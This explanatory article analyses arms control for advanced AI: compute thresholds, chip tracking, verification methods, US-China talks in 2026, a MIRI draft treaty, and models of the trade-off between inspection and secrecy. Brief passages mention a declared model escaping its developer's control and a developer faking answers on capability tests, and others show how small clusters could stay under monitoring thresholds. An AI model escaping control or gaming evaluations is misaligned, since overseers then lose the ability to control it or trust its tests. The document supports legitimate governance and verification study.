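# Arms control agreements for advanced AI: verification, residual risk and enforcement

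## What arms control is, and what a treaty on advanced AI would do

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit the weapons and military preparations they hold against each other, or at least make them visible. The classic definition, from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, makes it less violent if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. On this view, arms control is part of military strategy. A government accepts limits, as it buys weapons, because it expects them to make it safer. The parties need not trust or like each other, and no one should expect a government to stay in an agreement that no longer serves it.

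An arms control treaty on advanced AI would oblige states to limit or declare the development of the most capable AI systems, and would give each state a way to tell whether the others comply. No such treaty exists. Most proposals for one borrow their tools from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) accepts borrowing the methods of these agreements but not their strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability to the other. States racing to develop AI may have no comparable basis for restraint, because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly.

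### Training runs, chips and data centres

An AI model of the kind that powers a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers using huge amounts of text and other data until the model performs well. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model in this way. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it.

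Both take compute, which means the computing work and the hardware that does it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The hardware is mostly AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work. The standard point of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed for a hundred days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That many chips need a data centre, a building or campus with its own cooling, a fast internal network and a large electricity supply.

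Many proposals start with training because of its physical scale. Daley calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event. It takes chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before anyone has a finished model to use. But the same data centre may also serve paying customers, university research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so finding one reveals much less about its use than finding a missile silo, which has a single purpose.

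### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley uses a single reference case, which he calls deliberately demanding. In it, the United States and China each agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. Such a run may go ahead only if monitoring is also in place. An undeclared run above the threshold is a breach, whatever the model is for.

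Companies would do most of the daily work. Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a violation, the secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit under restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

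The logic of a treaty is easier to see with two parties, but two would not be enough in practice. Other countries host relevant chips and sell cloud services, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites, so a working regime would need to include those countries.

Any arms control agreement has five parts: a rule, monitoring, verification, a judgement of compliance, and enforcement. People who disagree about whether AI limits are "verifiable" are often talking about different parts, so it helps to follow one imagined case through all five.

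Suppose an agreement's rule is that parties must declare training runs above a threshold. A data centre in Texas, which Washington has reported under the agreement, draws close to full power for seven weeks, but Washington has declared no training run there. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, in this case the power readings, the operator's logs and the list of installed chips. Verification means using that information to reach a conclusion about the party's conduct. The secretariat's analysts might conclude that a run above the threshold probably took place, while granting that heavy inference for customers could explain part of the load.

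The operator then replies that two companies trained two separate models in the building, each below the threshold. More readings from the power meter will not settle the dispute, which is now about whether the rule counts two related runs as one. Somebody has to judge compliance, which means deciding whether the facts amount to a violation. If they do, enforcement is whatever the parties do to stop, reverse or punish the breach. Daley mentions closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as possible steps.

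Better technology helps mainly with monitoring and verification. Daley's example is zero-knowledge protocols, cryptographic methods for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it. A well-designed protocol can limit how much information an inspected state gives away. But Washington and Beijing would still have to make political choices about how much risk of undetected cheating each should accept and whom both would trust to interpret ambiguous evidence.

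### Warning, cap and ban

Under an agreement to declare training runs, each state may train any model it likes, provided it tells the other first. Under a cap, neither state may train above an agreed compute threshold, though both may continue work below it. A ban prohibits a whole kind of activity, such as training any general-purpose model more capable than today's, however little compute it takes.

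Earlier arms control agreements provide a precedent for each. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, but the agreement did not restrict the launches themselves. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons.

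Daley describes warning as a weaker bargain than a cap, because it reduces the cost of surprise without requiring either side to hold back. The same reasoning puts a cap below a ban. What matters is how much an honest party gives up, and where it stands if the other party cheats:

| Bargain | What an honest state gives up | Where it stands if its rival cheats unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Secrecy about the size and timing of its large runs | Surprised, but its own laboratories have kept working |
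| Cap | Secrecy, and all training above the threshold | Surprised, and behind in capability |
| Ban | The whole activity, perhaps with the teams and facilities behind it | Possibly facing a monopoly, with its own programme to rebuild |

A government can therefore tolerate the most missed violations under a warning agreement, fewer under a cap, and the fewest under a ban. But Daley thinks a warning agreement is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary technological lead would last. A government that expects to turn its lead into a permanent advantage gains little by telling its rival when to speed up.

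An agreement to declare large training runs can in some ways be harder to verify than a ban, even though it restricts less. If all large runs were illegal, any sign of one would be evidence of a breach. Under the agreement to declare, large runs are lawful and presumably common, so the inspecting party has to match each one to a declaration. However, a ban must also cover small projects, which are harder to detect because they leave only faint traces.

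Even the mildest version depends on timing. If inspectors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have, in Daley's terms, information rather than warning. Warning also helps people least if they fear the technology more than the rival state. If a properly declared model escapes its developer's control, the declaration has at best given the other government some time to prepare. People with that fear have reason to hold out for a cap or a ban.

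### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a duty to warn. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but did not formalise it. After meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), dates the first AI dialogue to that month's trade talks.

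Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Both Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet report all of this. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and says that both leaders chose the term, while Chinese official statements keep to "artificial intelligence".

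Washington and Beijing also disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On Monday, 28 September, after the visit had ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

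Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and come with no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. The September measures also do not yet include a full rule, one of the five parts of an agreement, because neither government has said publicly which incidents it would have to report.

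Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the talks for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). The article listed as open questions which events a state must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a state that fails to report. Answers would supply a rule and the beginnings of enforcement but no monitoring, so each government would still learn of an incident only when the other chose to tell it. The record of such communication is poor. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful when they interviewed him, because he thought an alert system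 requires no strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange or said who would staff the incident channel. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the round as scheduled for that month.

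Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the same report, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips earlier that week. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding covers how armed forces use AI, but it doesn't limit training or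 include anything an inspector could check.

Trump and Xi did not move closer on AI rules in Shenzhen either. Trump argued that rules could slow innovation, while Xi urged that people keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a particular treaty, but rival states could hardly use such tools without some form of verification.

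In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures are checks on companies and would not by themselves let one state verify what another is doing.

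On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to verification, but the outline leaves open whether any state could use them to examine another state's laboratories.

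## What the treaty would limit

The agreement to declare large training runs is based on the amount of compute used in training. A treaty could instead count AI chips, forbid models that score too high on tests of dangerous skills, restrict how companies and governments deploy models, or restrict how armed forces use them. Ideally, a treaty would limit something that inspectors can count, that a rival can observe from outside without the other state's help, and that tracks the danger, so that staying within the limit makes the parties safer. None of the five options meets all three criteria.

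| What the treaty limits | Can inspectors count it? | Can a rival see it from outside? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Only in large data centres | Loosely, because the same chips do harmless work |
| Training compute | Yes, with access to the site | Indirectly, from the size of the site | Roughly, and less well as methods improve |
| Measured capabilities | In part, through tests | Only in public products | Closely, if the tests are sound |
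| Deployment | Only with access to users' data | Only in public products | Closely, but much depends on who the user is |
| Military use | Weapons yes, their software no | Rarely | Closely for weapons, not for other risks |

### Why most proposals choose compute

Chips are the easiest to count, because they are physical objects that come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing them, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. But the number of chips is a poor measure of the danger, and a limit on chips would restrict harmless work along with risky training.

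A limit on training compute applies only to the activity that produces new models. Inspectors can calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Satellite images can help a rival estimate how much computing a large site could do in a month, but they can't show what the chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Smaller ones can look like ordinary buildings.

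The link between compute and danger is looser. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but governments are worried about the capabilities themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take because it has to reserve the chips beforehand. Inspectors can therefore apply a compute limit while there is still time to stop the run.

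Developing a model takes hardware, data and algorithms, and people can copy the last two in moments. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes hardware as the easiest of the three to control because it is physical.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, that a compute limit that inspectors can verify may still be a poor safety rule. Inspectors might prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, but the parties would still need a separate analysis of whether staying below that number addresses the risk they care about. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and both comply. A laboratory could still use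 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that helps terrorists design a pathogen, without breaking the agreement.

Baker and colleagues list other rules that states might adopt for the largest models, such as regular safety tests, safeguards on mass use, public disclosure, or a halt while a model poses unmanageable risks. Much of the work of verifying these rules is the same. Inspectors must first establish which models, data and code the chips processed, and can then run whatever test the rule requires. A treaty that began by limiting compute could therefore adopt a better rule later and keep much of its inspection system. However, the paper's methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and would not reliably detect much smaller work.

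### Capabilities, deployment and military use

A limit on measured capabilities would target the danger most directly. It might forbid any model that passes a test of skill at designing biological weapons. But by the time testers can examine a finished model, its developer can already use it. Harack and colleagues describe tests on unfinished versions, which would let inspectors stop a training run partway, but such tests would have to be fast, cheap and probably automatic.

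Tests can also fail. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise a test that arrives through its public service and fake the answers. Even perfect tests would miss a model the inspectors didn't know about.

Harack and colleagues judge that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development. People use models in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and the same request can be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it. A security engineer and a thief may both ask a model to find flaws in a bank's software. Inspectors would need to see private or secret requests and check a large share of them, because a small amount of use might be enough to help someone build a weapon. Most existing methods for checking that a particular model produced a particular answer are also many times slower than running the model itself.

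For these reasons, a treaty might limit training but not deployment. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers such a regime, in which anyone may run existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, states would have to gather and monitor even the small clusters able to run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. The approach therefore depends on existing models being safe to run.

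Military use is hard to observe. Analysts can count aircraft in a satellite picture but can't see what software is on board. A compute threshold offers little help because, as Baker and colleagues note, small models may often be good enough for narrow military tasks.

### A full draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation which holds that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles and a long commentary. It forbids the parties to develop artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

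Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI system is superintelligent, so the draft treaty sets numerical limits. It treats any unauthorised AI development above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues also expect numerical limits to prevent disputes over wording. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

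The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, and those in between need approval in advance. For these, the state must report the run and its estimated size to the treaty's technical body, and let the body's staff examine the training code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. The developer may use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model begins to show worrying abilities. The technical body may make exceptions, including to the ban, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

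The draft treaty has a separate rule for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from running these models, so their draft instead bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Enforcing these thresholds depends on knowing where the chips are, so the draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of the chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified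 their destruction. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but a smaller operator might have to move its hardware into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

Other articles cover chip factories, limits on research, short-notice inspections and withdrawal, which requires a year's notice. A council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members could respond to violations with sanctions or, in extreme cases, force.

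Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. The agreement to declare large runs would fit between the last two stages, since it adds monitoring but no limit.

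### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

To relate these thresholds to an actual data centre, we again assume that an H100 averages about 40% of its rated speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips working for 29 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips the same time. If the chips achieve only 30% of their rated speed, both runs take about 39 days. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so fewer of them could complete the same runs in the same time.

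The imagined data centre in Texas ran close to full power for seven weeks. If all of that computing went into a single training run, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP with about 5,900 H100s, or 10²⁴ FLOP with about 590. Whether the United States should have declared the run therefore depends on how many chips the data centre holds and where the two governments set the threshold.

A developer can reach a given FLOP threshold with fewer chips by running them for longer, so the threshold does not determine how large a site must be. A thousand H100s, for example, can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities is meant to make an illegal run impractically slow. The limit seems to work for new models, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

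The limit is weaker against further training of existing models. At the same rate, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, so a small laboratory could break that ban on hardware that nobody monitors. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in 18 days. (Scher and colleagues say "around one week", which assumes that the chips run at nearly their full rated speed.)

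### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

Other proposals set a much higher ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the thresholds in several of them. The global "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in 2025 would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, would both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP.

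*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier set the ban far lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP. It called both thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provided for a review at least once a year.

| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | What would begin at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | Regulation (Miotti, 2023) |
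| 10²² FLOP | 10 | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | Ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | Ban (Scher and colleagues; Miotti, 2023) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licensing (Aguirre; *A Narrow Path*) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | Ban (Aguirre; *A Narrow Path*) |

The proposals do not all count operations in the same way, so two treaties with the same numerical limit could allow different runs. Miotti's 2023 draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the total by using less precise numbers.

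Much of the thousandfold gap comes from how each proposal treats uncertainty. Definitions can't explain a difference that large. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also want a margin for better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same compute. Their ceiling is therefore below the compute used to train some models that already existed when they wrote, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

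A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would hold new training to roughly the scale of early 2023. According to MIRI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass that mark, and about 30 had done so by 2025. A ban at 10²⁷ would allow runs a hundred times larger. The higher limit makes sense if the serious danger lies well beyond GPT-4 and a licensing authority can tell which of the runs in between are safe. Scher and colleagues reject the second assumption because they think nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human values. People who agree on where the danger begins could therefore still disagree about the ceiling because they trust regulators to different degrees.

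The proposals with the highest ceilings also limit the speed of a computing cluster. *A Narrow Path* sets a maximum of 10¹⁹ operations a second and Aguirre 10²⁰, which match the rated speeds of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If 40% of that speed goes into useful work, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. A cluster at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years, so the speed limit is the main constraint in that proposal. Speed limits are also easier to check, because inspectors can count the chips in a building instead of adding up months of operations.

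Low compute limits are harder to police from outside because smaller sites can exceed them. A thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

A low threshold burdens developers much less if they only have to declare large training runs than if those runs are banned. The United States and China could therefore accept a lower threshold for declarations than for a ban, though their joint secretariat would have many more declarations to check.

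### Which agreements states could verify

Verification also depends on what kind of agreement states choose. Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify an example of each, both with today's means and after five years of serious effort. They split the fifth family, regulation, into regulation of data centres and regulation of weapons.

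| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and inference | No | Yes |
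| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and stopping dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Rules on the AI inside a weapon | Very limited | Limited |

The AI agreements that states could verify today resemble agreements they already have. Members of a joint project can see how it spends their money and uses their equipment. When one state gives another chips or knowledge, the main difficulty is that the recipient can't easily prove it will never misuse them, and better technology would help only a little.

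Rules for data centres improve the most. Harack and colleagues think that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider and more robust coverage would take one to three years of intense work. The same technology would help states detect an emergency. States would find it harder to agree on a way to stop one, because a rival could use a shared off-switch as a weapon.

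These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues suppose that developers can split a training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. The agreement to declare large training runs falls in the same category as the rules for data centres, so on these assumptions the United States and China could not verify it today. A version that covered only civilian companies might be workable sooner, because it would expose fewer secrets.

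The forecast also depends on governments making the effort, and there is little sign that they had done much by the following spring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that international proposals still depended on tools that did not yet exist in a form usable for governance, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

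Limits on AI in weapons remain very hard to verify even after five years of work, partly because of what Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. A drone's owner can install different software hours after an inspector approves it. A state could try to show that the AI has no physical means of firing the weapon, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. Either approach would require opening the design to inspection, and almost any detail of a weapon can help an enemy defeat it. Proving that the weapon runs the approved model would take hardware that, as far as Harack and colleagues know, nobody has built.

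Each weapon could also keep a tamper-evident record of its actions, which a neutral body would examine later, perhaps years after a war. This needs no speculative technology, but human examiners would learn a good deal about the inspected state's equipment and operations. For now, governments mostly check their own weapons against their own reading of the rules and show each other very little. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI leaves the United States and China free to continue doing this.

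## Why rival states would accept limits and inspection

Arms control is rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The case for adding one on large training runs has four steps:

1. The United States and China would each rather that both accept limits than that both race.
2. Each would gain by cheating if the other complied and noticed nothing.
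3. Inspection makes cheating harder to hide, but it also reveals secrets.
4. So a deal is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting party and tolerable to the inspected party.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state that restrained itself without an agreement might still face the same hazards from other states' AI, and have a weaker AI industry of its own.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspection because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. They think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the shortage of treaties, explains too little, because a state that complies can prove it by opening its factories and bases.

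### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The rival can respond to arming with war, sanctions or its own weapons, all of which are costly. Under a deal, the state promises not to arm and accepts inspection, and the rival offers it better terms in their other disputes. The model measures the rival's access by the probability that it would detect a secret programme in any one period, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

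The inspecting party needs enough access to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose the deal is worth 10 points more to the inspected party than a return to rivalry. A secret programme costs 0.6 points and has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and success is worth 70 points more than rivalry. Trying therefore brings an expected gain of 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 points. But the cheat loses the deal's 10 points if the programme succeeds, because the deal then ends, or if the programme fails and inspectors detect it. When the probability of detection is 0.6, the chance of losing the deal is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, for an expected loss of 6.4 points. Above that level of access, cheating no longer pays. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the model's discount on future gains.)

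The inspected party also limits how much access it will allow. Above some level, the inspecting party would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively than by keeping the deal. The inspected party can foresee this and will not allow that much access. If it will allow at most 0.5 and the inspecting party needs at least 0.6, there is no deal and neither would accept a compromise at 0.55, even though both governments would sincerely prefer a deal to none.

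A deal becomes possible if inspectors can collect the evidence they need while exposing fewer secrets. Suppose each unit of access leaks one unit of secrets, and the inspected party can tolerate a leak of 0.5. It will then accept at most 0.5 units of access, but the inspecting party needs 0.6. If engineers replace the visiting inspector with a meter that records little beyond total chip use, the leak falls to 0.7 per unit of access. The inspected party can then accept up to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, so any level between 0.6 and 0.71 will work. A deal would also be possible if satellites gave the inspecting party a detection probability of 0.6 from outside, because it would then need no access.

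But the deal works only within a narrow range. If the secret programme's chance of success rose from 10% to 12% per period, the inspecting party would need access of 0.75, and the deal would fail again.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if access leaked no secrets, a deal would always exist, however large the prize. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats does no better than one that never signed, because its rival sees the programme at once and responds just as it would have without a treaty. Signing makes neither side less secure and saves both the expense of a race. The size of the prize in AI therefore does not by itself rule out a treaty.

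However, the model treats arming only as an expense, whereas training AI also creates products that people want. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easier to verify than limits on military vehicles alone. The model does not count what their economies would have lost. A ban on large training runs would also sacrifice civilian benefits that the model leaves out. An agreement to declare the runs would largely avoid this loss, because they would still go ahead.

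### Evidence from Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran his bodyguard, and almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved that office or similarly sensitive sites, such as his palaces. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A data centre operator who turns inspectors away from one hall might likewise be protecting intelligence work unrelated to the treaty.

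Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary". A factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft, and Britain refused to admit them. Inspections would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

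The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how two rivals can avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Its later proposal opened only one production facility to inspection. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles made at the same plant. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections to inspection mostly protected bureaucratic incompetence.

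Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off probably explains a good share of failed arms control. The trade-off changed before the INF Treaty, but Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval also helped, by making each government less certain about the other. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement, but if it becomes less sure, it may decide that a closely monitored one is worth the risk.

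### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is much harsher for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access, and when integration is high, that access exposes more secrets.

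| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Example | What states achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Production of nuclear fuel | Rules with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | Limits checked by national intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Modern biotechnology, anti-satellite weapons | No effective verification |

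Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, the two shared boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the change in the rockets, and both probably helped.

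Biotechnology is the opposite case. Daley writes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. These problems help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, although he notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed.

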